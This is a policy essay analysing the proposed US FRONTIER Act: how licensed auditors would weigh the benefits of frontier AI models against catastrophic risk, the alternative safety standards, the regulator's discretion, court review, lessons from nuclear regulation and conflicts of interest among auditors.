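The work is more useful for showing what an auditor should measure. The danger depends heavily on who can use the model, and Anterola and colleagues found that only internal use clearly kept the added harm below $1 billion a year. A developer that sold access only to vetted customers would have to cut criminals' effective access to about 1.5% of what they would get from a public release. An IVO could check whether the developer had done this by measuring how often impostors pass the identity checks, how often attackers get past the filters and how well the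 company protects the weights.

Biological risk is harder, and Anterola and colleagues decided that there was too little evidence to set a number. They divide an attack into six stages, from planning and obtaining materials to releasing the agent and avoiding detection. The chance of success is the chance of completing every stage. Existing tests mostly cover planning and some of the steps in enhancing a pathogen. No agreed tests measure how much AI helps with stabilising an agent or spreading it, which take practical skill and equipment.

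This gap greatly affects the final probability. Suppose a model raises a novice's chance of completing the planning stage from 10% to 80%. If the later stages together succeed once in 1,000 tries, the chance of a successful attack rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,250. If they succeed once in a million tries, it rises only from 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1.25 million. A good experiment can establish the eightfold increase, but the Act's test depends on the final probability and the number of people who will try.

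Ziosi and colleagues note that loss of control over a model has no relevant historical record. Auditors can ask experts for their personal probabilities, as *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests doing when experts disagree about how likely something is. This is better than leaving the number blank, but it also lets an IVO change the verdict by changing its experts.

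### Five other standards

Congress could have chosen a different standard. The table applies five alternatives to the model in the illustration, assuming that the pandemic has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year and that the developer has not installed a $10 million monitoring system.

| Standard | Verdict on the example | What the auditor has to measure | Can current methods measure it? |
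|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act: benefits outweigh risk | Passes | Benefits, probability and loss | Benefits roughly, probability no |
| Fixed numerical limit | Fails | Probability of catastrophe | No |
| Added risk | Depends on the baseline | Change in risk from the baseline | Partly |
| Reduction as far as reasonably practicable | Fails until the developer installs the system | Cost and effect of each further safeguard | Partly |
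| Reasonable care | Probably fails | What a careful developer would have done | Mostly, where good practice exists |
| Developer's own thresholds | Depends on what the developer wrote | Whether the model has crossed them | Only if they are precise |

**A fixed numerical limit.** Under the safety goals of the US nuclear regulator, the NRC, a reactor should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of sudden accidental death that an average person nearby already faces. About 200,000 Americans die in accidents each year. If the whole country counted as the reactor's neighbourhood, the limit would be 200 expected deaths a year, and a pandemic that killed a million Americans could have an annual probability of at most 1 in 5,000. This is about 19 times stricter than the Act's test in the illustration, and a developer can't loosen it by predicting larger benefits. (These are goals, and the legal rule for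 licensing a reactor, "adequate protection", is much vaguer.)

Other industries also set limits on risk. In US aviation, a failure that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and landing safely should happen no more than once in a billion flight hours. Britain's nuclear regulator treats an annual risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant as unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Engineers can apply such limits because they can test parts thousands of times and combine the failure rates. But a terrorist blocked by an AI model's filter will look for a way round it, so past tests predict future failures less reliably.

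No current method can show that an AI model meets a limit like this, and developers haven't set one for themselves. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored OpenAI's framework 0% on whether it states its tolerance for each risk as a numerical severity and probability. Fixed limits can also be too strict. Paul Libus, a lawyer at Van Ness Feldman, complains that the NRC tries to eliminate even very remote risks and ignores the benefits of new reactors. A fixed limit could likewise block a model that would help to cure diseases, which is the best argument for counting benefits somewhere.

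**Added risk.** Many developers compare a new model with what already exists. If a rival's model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of contributing to the pandemic and the new one has a 1 in 900 chance, the new model adds only 1 in 9,000. European transport regulators apply a related principle that a new system must be at least as safe as existing ones. An auditor could compare how well novices perform with the new model and with an existing one. Experiments can measure this difference fairly well for planning and laboratory advice, but not the change in the number of attacks.

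But the baseline moves. If ten models in a row each add 1 in 1,000 to the risk of the one before, each step looks small, but the tenth carries a risk of about 1 in 100. Ziosi and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" dynamic. OpenAI avoids it for biological weapons by comparing its models with the tools available in 2021. The FRONTIER Act also partly avoids it. Its definition excludes harm from information available elsewhere, but only if the source is something other than an AI foundation model, so a developer can't excuse dangerous information by pointing to a rival's chatbot. The developer might still argue that help from a free model is "publicly available" assistance, which the definition also excludes.

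**Reduction as far as reasonably practicable.** British safety law requires companies to keep reducing a risk until further measures would cost grossly more than they are worth. Regulators usually combine this with a maximum level of risk that companies may not exceed, whatever the cost. The developer in the example would have to install the $10 million monitoring system and then consider the next safeguard.

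An auditor applying this standard rarely needs to know the exact probability of a catastrophe. If the monitoring system cuts the risk by 90%, it is worth $10 million whether the original risk was 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000, since even in the second case it prevents $117 million of expected loss. A tenfold error in the probability would reverse the verdict under the Act's test but would make no difference here. The auditor does need to know how well each safeguard works. Red teams can measure how often known attacks get past a filter, but Ziosi and colleagues warn that there is little evidence on how AI safeguards perform over time in real use. The standard also sets no upper limit on risk, so a model that stayed very dangerous after every practicable safeguard would pass.

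**Reasonable care** is the ordinary standard in American negligence law. In Judge Learned Hand's well-known 1947 version, a person is careless if they omit a precaution that would have cost less than the expected harm it would have prevented. The Act's formula is similar, but it weighs all the model's benefits against all the catastrophic harm it might do, while Hand's weighs the cost of one precaution against the harm from omitting it. The developer that skipped the monitoring system would probably be careless under Hand's formula, although it passes the Act's test.

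Auditors can apply this standard by comparing a developer's practices with those of its competitors, relying more on documents and interviews than on probability estimates. But if every developer neglects the same danger, the comparison will make them all look careful. Courts can find a whole industry careless, but a private auditor might hesitate to do so.

A compliance audit uses the developer's own thresholds as the standard. California's SB 53 takes a similar approach, which *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) defends as a way to gather evidence while so much about AI is uncertain. The weakness of this standard is that developers can promise very little. *Congress Should Do Something* (Charlie Bullock, 2026) gives the example of xAI, which complies with the California law by publishing a cursory framework.

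How a company responds to a test result can depend heavily on what it wrote in its own framework, as events in April 2026 show. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the 32-step simulated attack in two of ten attempts, and OpenAI classified it as "High" risk under its framework and added safeguards. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the attack three times as often, but Anthropic had dropped cyberattacks from the thresholds in its framework, so the result triggered nothing under that framework. A compliance audit could have passed both companies.

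Many thresholds are also too vague to check. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) finds that phrases such as "meaningful uplift" lack the numbers needed to enforce them consistently. Anthropic wrote in April 2026 that it was hard to be confident whether a model had passed its lower threshold for biological and chemical weapons. It added that its higher threshold, taken literally, would cover many models already in use.

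Thresholds can be more precise than this. Anterola and colleagues propose that developers add safeguards as soon as a model can complete the whole simulated attack at all, within a limit of 100 million tokens (the pieces of text a model processes). The limit has to be fixed because models succeed more often when they can use more tokens. The number of trials also has to be fixed, because a model that succeeds in two of ten attempts might have a true success rate anywhere from 3% to 56%. An auditor could run this test today to find out what the model can do, but an IVO would still have to judge how much harm is likely to follow.

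### Who does the weighing first

*FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), objects that the bill lets developers make the first cost-benefit judgment about whether a risk is acceptable, even though they have a strong incentive to release risky models. The IVO reviews that judgment later, and its recommendations don't clearly bind the developer. The developer will also supply most of the evidence about benefits, because it has the sales forecasts.

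Even a company that estimates the risk honestly can expect to profit from a release that fails the Act's test by a wide margin. Suppose the developer in the illustration expects $20 billion in profit from the model. A pandemic might ruin the company, but it can't lose more than it is worth, say $1 trillion. The release is therefore worthwhile for the company at any probability below 1 in 50, about five times the level at which the model fails the public test. Fear of prison or a guilty conscience might make its managers more careful than the finances alone would.

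Supporters of the bill reply that technical rules written into the statute would soon be out of date. King adds that the model itself may eventually stop being the right thing to regulate. Fathom says the bill sets one public standard and lets competing IVOs improve their methods. The risk of rules going out of date is a strong argument against putting a particular test in the statute. For example, a 2024 law requiring models to fail a certain hacking exercise would probably be useless by now.

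It is a much weaker argument against deciding how much risk is acceptable. American aviation regulators have used a limit of one failure per billion flight hours since at least 1988, despite enormous changes in how manufacturers build aircraft. A survey in the files of California's utilities regulator, the CPUC, found that regulators in other industries typically set a basic risk tolerance first, and companies then add their own. Supporters expected something similar from the June draft. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner opinion piece by a Fathom author, said CAISI would decide what counted as acceptable risk, with advice from security agencies and outside experts. Under the July bill, the Under Secretary writes minimum requirements for assessments, but nobody has to turn "outweigh" into a limit.

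It would make more sense to require developers to adopt every reasonably practicable safeguard, and to add an upper limit on risk that no benefit could excuse, than to rely on a numerical limit alone. IVOs couldn't yet show whether a model met such a limit. They can already assess much of the first requirement. For the second, they could give a range instead of a single probability and treat a model as too dangerous if a credible part of the range lay above the limit. Neither rule would tie IVOs to a particular test, and a developer could not satisfy either by forecasting higher sales.

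## What a vague standard lets regulators do

Under the FRONTIER Act, only the Secretary of Commerce can order a developer to hold back a model, and only when the risk is imminent. But the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security can make things harder or easier for developers by being strict or lenient about auditors' plans for assessing them. The largest developers can't comply with the law without an IVO, and no organisation can act as an IVO without a licence. The Under Secretary decides whether each applicant's plan is adequate, and the Act's test of acceptable risk leaves much of that decision to the official's judgment.

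Officials have a lot of room for judgment even when everyone agrees on the evidence. Suppose anyone can download the model from the earlier pandemic example, which brings $50 billion of benefits in its first year. A lenient official could approve a plan that counts all the benefits, one year of risk and 100,000 deaths at $13 million each. The model would break even at a 1 in 26 annual chance of contributing to the pandemic. A strict official could insist on counting only the customers' $30 billion, ten years of risk and a million deaths, which would move the break-even point to about 1 in 4,300 a year. The Act doesn't clearly rule out either method. A model with a 1 in 500 annual chance would pass easily under the lenient plan and fail badly under the strict one.

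An IVO also has good reason to guess what the Under Secretary wants, because it can lose its licence if the Under Secretary decides that models it verified fell short. If the Under Secretary said in a speech that auditors ought to be "realistic about benefits", an IVO whose whole income depended on its licence would probably give benefits more weight. The speech would be hard to challenge in court, because American courts usually review only an agency's final decisions.

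The National Rifle Association (NRA), a gun-rights group, has accused Maria Vullo, formerly New York's top financial regulator, of using intermediaries in this way. It alleged that in 2018, while in office, she told executives at the insurance market Lloyd's that she would be less interested in unrelated violations if they stopped insuring gun groups. In 2024 the Supreme Court held unanimously that this conduct, if it happened, violated the NRA's right to free speech. An appeals court later ruled that the NRA still couldn't recover damages from Vullo. An AI developer would have an even weaker case unless it could show that the official was punishing it for its speech.

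### An official who wants models held back

A regulator could not restrain developers by refusing every licence, because the duty to retain an IVO begins only after the first licence is granted. It would do better to license one very demanding organisation and reject the rest. A year later, every company in the top tier would have to hire that organisation or face penalties of up to $1 million a day. The IVO could then refuse to call any developer's safeguards adequate until the developer had ruled out dangers that no current method can rule out.

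The Under Secretary could add to the pressure by ordering extra assessments. The text before the U.S. House of Representatives allows these at any time to "reproduce or validate" earlier findings and does not limit their number. Each new report would require the developer to write another response.

The developer could still release its model, as ARI complains, but an unfavourable report could do a lot of commercial damage. In June 2026 Dean Ball, who had proposed the opt-in scheme of 2025, predicted in *What Should Be Done* that few large corporations would use models from an uncertified lab, and that such a lab would struggle to find insurance. He also pointed out that developers recover much of the cost of training a model in the few months before competitors catch up. An official who delayed a release by three months might destroy much of the model's value even if the developer eventually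 won every argument.

Others could limit what a strict official does, though. Only the US attorney general, or a state attorney general who has opted in, can sue for the penalties. The Secretary appoints the Under Secretary, who has no fixed term, and could presumably fire one who angered the industry too much. An applicant denied a licence could also sue.

### An official who wants models waved through

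It would be much easier for the Under Secretary to be lenient. The Under Secretary could approve a plan that relied on developers' own test results and sales forecasts, write weak minimum requirements and never order an extra assessment. If an IVO reported an imminent catastrophic risk, the Secretary could act but would not have to. Or the office could leave every application undecided, so that nobody ever had to hire an IVO.

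Licensing one lenient IVO might be enough to lower the standard for every developer. Each developer chooses its own IVO, so they could all hire the lenient one, however strict the others were. An official who wanted high standards would have to reject every weak applicant.

The effects of leniency would also last longer than those of strictness. If a strict official refused a good applicant, the applicant could try again under the next official. But licences don't expire, so an official who inherited a weak IVO would have to establish one of the Act's grounds to revoke its licence. One ground is models' failure to meet the risk test, which would be hard to prove because the test supports such different answers.

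This is a realistic possibility. Bullock, writing in July about the earlier draft, noted that Howard Lutnick, the Secretary of Commerce, had generally signalled scepticism about AI safety concerns. Under the FRONTIER Act, Lutnick would choose the Under Secretary without a Senate vote. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, suggests that the lack of a vote may be a drafting accident. In the June draft, most of the Under Secretary's duties belonged to CAISI's director, whom the Secretary would also have appointed. The drafters seem to have given the job a grander title and kept the method of appointment.

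Bullock argued that Congress should create a federal system even if the Commerce Department ran it badly at first, because a later crisis might make officials take it more seriously. This is a good argument for having the statute, but it would be stronger if the licences granted by the first official expired before the crisis.

### What happened in June 2026

Officials have already restricted frontier models without a published standard. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used its export control powers to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5, which in practice forced Anthropic to withdraw the model from the public. The administration also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 models to vetted partners. Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) reports that members of Congress from both parties demanded to know the legal basis for the export controls, and that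 Legion LegalTech, a legal technology firm, sued. The department withdrew the controls at the end of the month but reserved the right to reconsider.

Ball complained that nobody, including the administration, knew what a developer had to do to get permission, though he did not think the safety concerns were illegitimate. He expected officials to refuse every request until someone wrote a standard. This is plausible, because an official who permits a dangerous model will be blamed for the harm it does, while the benefits of a blocked model are harder to see. It suggests that officials under pressure after a frightening incident will usually use vague powers to restrict models. In quieter times, industry lobbying will probably push them to be more permissive.

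Ball's solution was for the government to license private auditors, perhaps through a council of appointed officials that would approve the ones it deemed trustworthy. But "trustworthy" is as vague as anything he was complaining about. His proposal would move the official's discretion from models to auditors, which would make it less direct but not much smaller. (He was about to join OpenAI when he wrote this, and said that the proposal was his own.)

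Bullock saw a serious problem in the same events, because the government had been caught by surprise and had improvised with powers designed for other purposes, giving Anthropic no due process. Even so, he wanted to give officials broad power to write regulations. Illinois's audit law doesn't explicitly give any agency this kind of power, so its reference to "generally accepted auditing standards" will remain vague until auditors develop such standards. A federal agency with this power could specify what an audit must include and update the requirements later.

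Defenders of licensing say the alternative is worse. In response to the fear of a standing government veto over new models, Third Way's *Check Before Launch* says that such a veto is already the status quo. It argues for a system that brings independent oversight into the development process and reliably identifies dangerous models. King describes the Commerce Department's role under the Act as setting criteria for licences and intervening only when a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk. This describes the department's formal powers accurately but understates how much it could achieve through the criteria.

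Other critics have worried more about weak enforcement than about excessive power. J.B. Branch of the consumer group Public Citizen told the Washington Examiner that the June draft was "just words on paper" without federal workers to enforce it.

The FRONTIER Act would make a repeat of June harder, because a developer could sue if officials restricted its model over an imminent catastrophic risk without using the Act's emergency procedure. But this protection doesn't cover restrictions on other grounds, such as a serious but more distant danger, and it doesn't clearly apply to an official who licenses only very demanding auditors. By making direct restrictions harder, the Act might encourage officials to pressure developers through the licensing system, where the pressure would be harder to see.

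### When a precise rule is worth writing

Legal scholars call a law such as "drive no faster than 65 miles an hour" a rule and one such as "drive at a reasonable speed" a standard. In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), Louis Kaplow, an economist and law professor at Harvard, argued mainly that the two differ in when someone decides what the law requires. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before anyone acts. Under a standard, drivers have to guess what a judge will later consider reasonable, and the judge has to decide in each case.

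A rule therefore costs more to write, while a standard costs more to apply. This means that the number of cases matters. If D is the extra cost of writing the rule, N the number of cases, S the cost of applying the standard once and R the cost of applying the rule once, the rule is cheaper when:

N × (S − R) > D

Suppose a precise rule for assessing AI developers costs $18 million more to write than a vague standard, but saves $1.5 million of argument in each assessment. The rule pays for itself after 12 assessments. The top tier has perhaps six companies, and each needs a report at least every six months, so they would reach 12 within a year.

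Whether the rule lasts that long depends on what it covers. A rule prescribing a particular hacking test might be out of date in six months. By then it would have applied to six assessments and saved $9 million, half of what it cost to write. A rule on whether a developer's profit counts as a benefit could easily last ten years, apply to 120 assessments and save $180 million. These figures are invented, but the second rule would still save much more than the first even if they were far off.

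Fast progress in AI is therefore a reason to keep test methods flexible, as King and Fathom want. It doesn't justify leaving open whose benefits count or how many years of risk to include, because those choices hardly depend on how the next model works.

In comments on a draft California report, LawAI said that lawmakers need some threshold to decide which models a law covers, but that any threshold will eventually become obsolete. Numerical ones, such as limits on training compute, are especially at risk. LawAI recommended making thresholds quick and easy to update. An agency can usually update them faster than Congress can, which is a good reason to put such numbers in regulations rather than in statute.

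Kaplow also considered who has to find out what the law means. Six rich companies can afford lawyers to interpret a vague standard. A nonprofit with 30 researchers that is thinking of becoming an IVO might not be able to, and so might never apply. A standard can gradually become something like a rule as people learn from earlier decisions what to expect. But they can learn this only if they can read the decisions, and the Act does not require the Under Secretary to publish reasons for granting or refusing a licence.

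### How "adequate protection" got its meaning

The United States has regulated nuclear power under a vague safety standard for more than seventy years. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 requires regulators to find that a nuclear plant will provide "adequate protection to the health and safety of the public", but doesn't define the phrase.

In an early case, a vague safety standard let the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both regulated and promoted nuclear power, allow construction of a reactor before its safety had been established. In 1956 a group of companies wanted to build an experimental reactor, Fermi 1, about 30 miles from Detroit. The AEC's expert committee advised that there was not enough information to be sure the reactor could run at that site without danger to the public. The AEC kept the committee's report from the public and issued a construction permit anyway. Trade unions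 sued, and in 1961 the Supreme Court sided with the AEC by seven votes to two, holding that it could leave the final finding on safety until the plant was ready to operate. Part of the reactor's fuel melted in 1966, without significant harm to anyone outside the plant.

Courts continued to give the regulators great freedom. In 1968 a federal appeals court called the statute "virtually unique" in how much responsibility it left to the agency. The same court limited that freedom in 1987, when it ruled that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had taken over regulation from the AEC, could not consider cost when deciding what adequate protection required. The NRC could still consider cost when deciding whether to demand more than that. Two years later the court accepted that the NRC didn't have to define "adequate protection" and could work out its meaning case by case.

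The regulators gave "adequate protection" meaning by writing rules. After nearly two years of proceedings on emergency cooling, for example, the AEC decided that a reactor's fuel cladding must stay below 2,200°F in a loss-of-coolant accident. An engineer can calculate whether a design meets that limit. The NRC now presumes that a plant complying with its regulations provides adequate protection. The phrase itself matters mainly when something happens that the regulators did not foresee, or when they want to change the rules.

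Regulators have still used their remaining discretion to make lenient decisions. In 2001 the NRC was worried about cracks in certain reactors and wanted the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio to shut down for an inspection by the end of the year, but it let the owner wait until February. Workers then found that acid had eaten through about six inches of steel at the top of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin liner to hold back the pressure. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had allowed the delay largely to spare the owner the cost of an early shutdown.

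The meaning of "adequate protection" has also changed with the people applying it. After the Fukushima disaster in Japan, the NRC decided in 2012 that adequate protection required American plants to have extra emergency equipment. It also had plant operators recalculate the hazards from floods and earthquakes. In 2019, under the same statute, the commissioners voted three to two against a general requirement to protect the equipment against the recalculated hazards.

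It is hard to tell how much this approach has cost. New American reactors became far more expensive in the 1970s and 1980s, and critics blame a regulator that could always ask for more. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction Call for a New Approach to Engineering Design* (Eash-Gates et al., 2020) found that indirect costs, such as supervising workers, accounted for more than half of the increase between 1976 and 1987. It also found that safety regulations explained only part of a later rise in the cost of containment buildings. But changes in regulation can cause delays and extra supervision, so the regulator may still be responsible for some of the indirect costs.

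American commercial reactors have a good safety record. No accident at one is known to have killed a member of the public through radiation, although the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 came close to being worse. The vague standard probably contributed little to this record compared with the detailed rules and the thousands of people who wrote and enforced them.

An AI regulator could follow the same path, but it would have a harder time. A rule about cladding temperature can last for decades because the physics of boiling water doesn't change. The NRC also began with an established agency's staff and files, whereas the FRONTIER Act gives the Under Secretary neither staff nor money. Without staff or money, the Under Secretary might leave the phrase "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation" about as vague as it is in the Act.

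### What a court would check

Notice and comment requires the Under Secretary to respond to significant objections to a draft regulation, but it doesn't apply to individual licences. An official who wanted more discretion could write regulations that mostly repeated the statute, then make the real decisions one licence at a time.

The Act sets out special procedures for court review only for emergency orders, but an applicant that is refused a licence could still sue under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how federal agencies make decisions. That law requires an agency to give at least brief reasons for a refusal, and a court can set aside a decision that is "arbitrary" or "capricious". To meet this standard, the agency must mainly have considered the important evidence and explained how it reached its conclusion.

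Two Supreme Court decisions from June 1983 show how differently courts can treat an agency's reasoning. In one, insurers challenged the Reagan administration's repeal of a rule requiring airbags or automatic seatbelts in cars. The Court ruled against the government because it had not explained why it didn't require airbags alone. In the other, environmentalists challenged the NRC's assumption that permanently stored nuclear waste would not leak. The Court upheld the assumption and said that judges should be most deferential when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science. An Under Secretary's estimate of catastrophic risk looks much more like the prediction about nuclear waste. With a competent written explanation, the office could probably defend either a strict or a lenient reading of the same evidence.

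Courts may be less deferential about what the statute means. Until 2024 they generally accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* the Supreme Court ended that practice and told judges to interpret the law themselves. But it also recognised that Congress can give an agency discretion by using flexible words such as "appropriate" or "reasonable". "Adequate" is probably such a word, so judges might decide whether "benefits" include a developer's profits but let the Under Secretary decide whether a plan is adequate. Bullock warned that courts have recently been sceptical of agencies that read broad powers into a statute, so an official who tried to turn licensing into a general power to block models could well lose.

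Courts would probably reject the constitutional arguments that the law gives the agency too little guidance or private auditors too much power. Under the nondelegation doctrine, Congress must give an agency an "intelligible principle". The Supreme Court has not struck down a federal statute for lacking one since 1935, and in 2001 it unanimously upheld an instruction to set air quality standards "requisite to protect the public health". An instruction to weigh benefits against catastrophic risks is at least as informative. In 2025 the Court also rejected a challenge to a telephone and internet subsidy that a private company helps to run, partly because the government kept the final say. An IVO has even less formal power than that company, since it only recommends.

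The vagueness doctrine protects people from punishment under a law that doesn't make clear what it forbids. Developers would find it hard to use here, because the Act punishes them for clearer offences, such as shutting out an auditor or missing a deadline, rather than for failing the risk test. Courts designed the doctrine for direct commands, so it mostly doesn't reach a system that controls developers indirectly.

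Lawsuits would also do more to restrain a strict official than a lenient one. A refused applicant has an obvious injury, but a citizen who thinks the office has licensed a bad auditor would have to persuade a judge that a slightly higher chance of a future pandemic counts as an injury. A better IVO that was losing clients to the bad one might be able to sue as a competitor. If the office did nothing, a challenger would have to show that the delay was unreasonable, and courts give agencies a lot of time. Even a successful case might take a year or two, and by then the models would be obsolete.

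### Repairing the test

Congress could reduce this discretion without writing detailed technical rules. The most useful change would be to specify in law whose benefits count and how many years of risk to include. In the pandemic example, the strict and lenient break-even points differed by a factor of about 170. Fixing those two choices would reduce the difference to a factor of ten, which comes from the disagreement over the number of deaths. A regulation could narrow that too by giving standard scenarios for each kind of catastrophe.

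A numerical limit on risk would shift officials' discretion from the limit to how risk is measured. If the law required the annual chance of a catastrophe to stay below 1 in 5,000, an official could still approve auditors whose methods tended to produce low estimates, or only those whose methods tended to produce high ones. A limit would at least stop a lenient official from excusing a high risk by pointing to large benefits.

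Presumptions worked well for the NRC. The Under Secretary could publish a list of accepted test methods and presume that a plan's testing was adequate if it used them, unless the office had contrary evidence. Applicants would know what to aim for and could still propose better methods. The list would need frequent updates, or applicants could pass with obsolete tests.

A presumption against delay would be risky. If the law treated every application as approved after 120 days of silence, a lenient official could license weak auditors by ignoring their applications. Treating silence as a refusal that the applicant could appeal at once would be safer.

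TechFreedom's *For Innovative Space Activities, Mission Authorization Is the Right Model* describes the harm that a system without deadlines or appeals can do. Applicants for space licences "waited and waited", and those who were turned down could not appeal. The FRONTIER Act already contains a better procedure, but only for emergency orders. A developer that contests a provisional order gets a decision within 30 days and can see the information the Secretary relied on, and the Secretary must show that adequate evidence supports the order. Congress could give licence applicants much the same rights, though it would make sense to still require them to show that their methods work.

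Appeals by applicants would do nothing about licences that were granted too easily. Congress could let state attorneys general who have opted in request a review of those licences. They already receive IVOs' reports, so they could see which auditors did poor work.

Requiring the office to publish written reasons for its decisions would help with both kinds of abuse. In a useful decision, the official would state which benefits they counted, what range of probabilities the applicant's methods could detect and why that was good enough. Anyone could then compare the decision with earlier ones and see whether the office was treating one developer's preferred auditor more leniently than another's. The office would have to leave out details that might help an attacker, but these would rarely include the official's reasoning.

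Congress could strengthen the expert panels that the FRONTIER Act already requires. The panels advise the Under Secretary, but nobody has to publish their advice or explain why the office rejected it. Congress dealt with a similar problem in 1957, after the AEC had ignored its advisers on the Fermi 1 reactor and hidden their report. It made the advisory committee permanent and required it to publish its reports on reactors. Requiring the panels' advice to be published and any rejection explained would cost almost nothing. An official could still overrule the experts, as the AEC did, but would have to do so in public.

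Congress could also divide the licensing power. If several agencies could each grant a licence, no single official could block a good applicant, but weak applicants would go to the most lenient agency. Banks have chosen regulators this way. In 2007 Countrywide, a huge mortgage lender, switched to the Office of Thrift Supervision, a federal regulator with a reputation for leniency. Countrywide was close to collapse within a year, and Congress later abolished the office. Requiring every applicant to satisfy two agencies would have the opposite fault, since either agency could block a good applicant.

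A council that voted on each licence would be a better compromise. One eccentric or partisan member could not decide the outcome alone, and dissenting members could publish their objections, as NRC commissioners do. The council would be less independent than it might once have been, because in June 2026 the Supreme Court ended the legal protections that stopped presidents from firing agency officials at will. A president who disliked the council's decisions could replace its members, although that would attract more attention than speaking privately to a single Under Secretary.

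None of these changes would remove a weak auditor that already had a licence. The simplest remedy is to restore the June draft's periodic relicensing, perhaps every three years. A new official could then correct a predecessor's leniency without having to prove that anything had gone wrong.

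## Who chooses and pays the auditor

Under the FRONTIER Act, the government decides which organisations may act as IVOs, but each developer chooses one of them, negotiates its fee and can hire a different one later. An IVO that tells a developer to hold back a profitable model is therefore criticising the company that pays it. LawAI calls this a key design flaw and notes that developers would typically choose and pay their auditors under the state schemes too.

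### Two auditors and three clients

Suppose three developers must each hire one of two auditors licensed by the government. The strict auditor spends $3 million on each assessment, mostly on trying to break the developer's safeguards, and charges $4 million. The lenient one reads documents, spends $1 million and charges $2 million. One developer has good safeguards. The other two have a weakness that only the strict auditor would find, and that would cost them $30 million each in repairs and lost sales if it were reported.

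The two careless developers each save $32 million by hiring the lenient auditor. The careful developer has nothing to hide, but it hires the lenient auditor too because doing so saves $2 million. The strict auditor now has no clients. It can close, or it can do cheaper assessments and stop finding expensive problems. Either way, the result is a race to the bottom in which strict assessments disappear, although neither auditor has lied.

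Customers could stop the race if they paid more for models that had passed a strict audit. If the strict auditor's report added more than $2 million in sales, the careful developer would stay with that auditor, and buyers might start to doubt the other two. But buyers would have to know which auditor was strict, and they bear little of the harm from a catastrophe. The government could also stop the race by refusing the lenient auditor a licence, if officials could tell which auditor was lenient.

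The problem is worse when an auditor has few clients. An accounting firm with 100 clients of equal size loses 1% of its income when one leaves, while the lenient auditor in the example would lose a third. With perhaps six companies in the Act's top tier, every IVO would be closer to the lenient auditor's position. Tech Policy Press's *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* warns that many existing assessors are small enough to become financially dependent on the companies they assess.

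Developers can also use access to their models to pressure auditors. Brundage and colleagues point out that assessors need good relations with a developer to get access to its next model, which may tempt them to soften their findings. The Act gives IVOs a legal right of access, but a developer can in practice end that right by replacing its IVO.

A developer can also offer jobs to an auditor's staff. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) imagines a company offering its evaluator a job at four times his salary, plus shares. Bak-Coleman criticises the independence rules of the AI Evaluator Forum, whose founding members include METR and Transluce, and says the forum's check on employment misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending offers.

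Funding auditors through donations doesn't fully solve the problem. Bak-Coleman also complains that the forum's rules let an evaluator's donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports attacks on some evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has long funded work on AI risk. A donor with strong views about AI could push an auditor to be too strict as easily as a client could push it to be lenient.

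### What the laws leave to the developer

The clearest independence rules in the text before the U.S. House of Representatives apply to compliance audits, which matter less than adequacy assessments. A developer can't hire a compliance auditor if either has a financial interest in the other, and it can't make the fee depend on the result. These rules are sensible, but they cover only the current contract. Every auditor would know that a developer could pay the full fee for an unfavourable audit and hire someone else the next year.

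For IVOs, the Act leaves most of the details to the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The licensing regulations must require IVOs to report where their funding and revenue come from, and to "self-audit" their staff and leaders for independence from the AI industry. An IVO's lead partner must also certify in each report that the IVO has no conflicts of interest, as the regulations define them. The Act doesn't itself ban fees that depend on the result of an adequacy assessment, though the Under Secretary almost certainly would.

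Conflicts of interest will be awkward to define. An IVO that gets all its income from two AI developers is hardly independent of the industry in the ordinary sense, but the Act makes that arrangement normal. The regulations will have to accept client fees and decide which other ties count as conflicts. They should at least cover job offers, recent employment and donors' shareholdings, since a donor's name reveals little if nobody knows what the donor owns.

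The developer would still decide which IVO to hire, for how long and at what price. The Act's rules on IVOs don't stop the developer from replacing one after a bad report or require it to explain why. The Act also protects IVOs from nearly all lawsuits over catastrophes, so a lenient IVO would have little reason to fear being sued by victims.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) would watch for these problems in its annual report on the market. It must evaluate how independent IVOs are, identify threats to their independence and recommend changes to Congress, but it has no power to make the changes itself. The most useful number it could publish would be how often developers replaced an IVO within a year of an unfavourable report, compared with a favourable one. With six developers, though, a pattern might take many years to show.

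State rules leave developers similar freedom to choose their auditors. California's SB 813, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2026 without the liability shield that LawAI describes, lets a developer that wants an audit pick its own IVO. In Illinois, the developer hires the compliance auditor that the law requires. Connecticut's certificates may give developers more reason than either to shop for a favorable auditor because, as LawAI notes, the certificates would help a company in court. California's proposed ASSURE Act is the exception, since the state would assign the evaluators.

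Ball's opt-in scheme includes a safeguard against lenient auditors. If a private body loses its licence, all its clients lose their protection from lawsuits. Suppose that protection is worth $500 million to a developer, and choosing a lenient body would save it $20 million. The lenient body is then the better choice only if the developer thinks the chance of losing the protection is below 4%. This incentive works only if developers believe the government would revoke the licence of a body that certified several of the country's largest AI companies. It also can't work under the FRONTIER Act, which gives developers no protection to lose. A developer whose IVO lost its licence would only have to hire another.

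### The Gujarat trial

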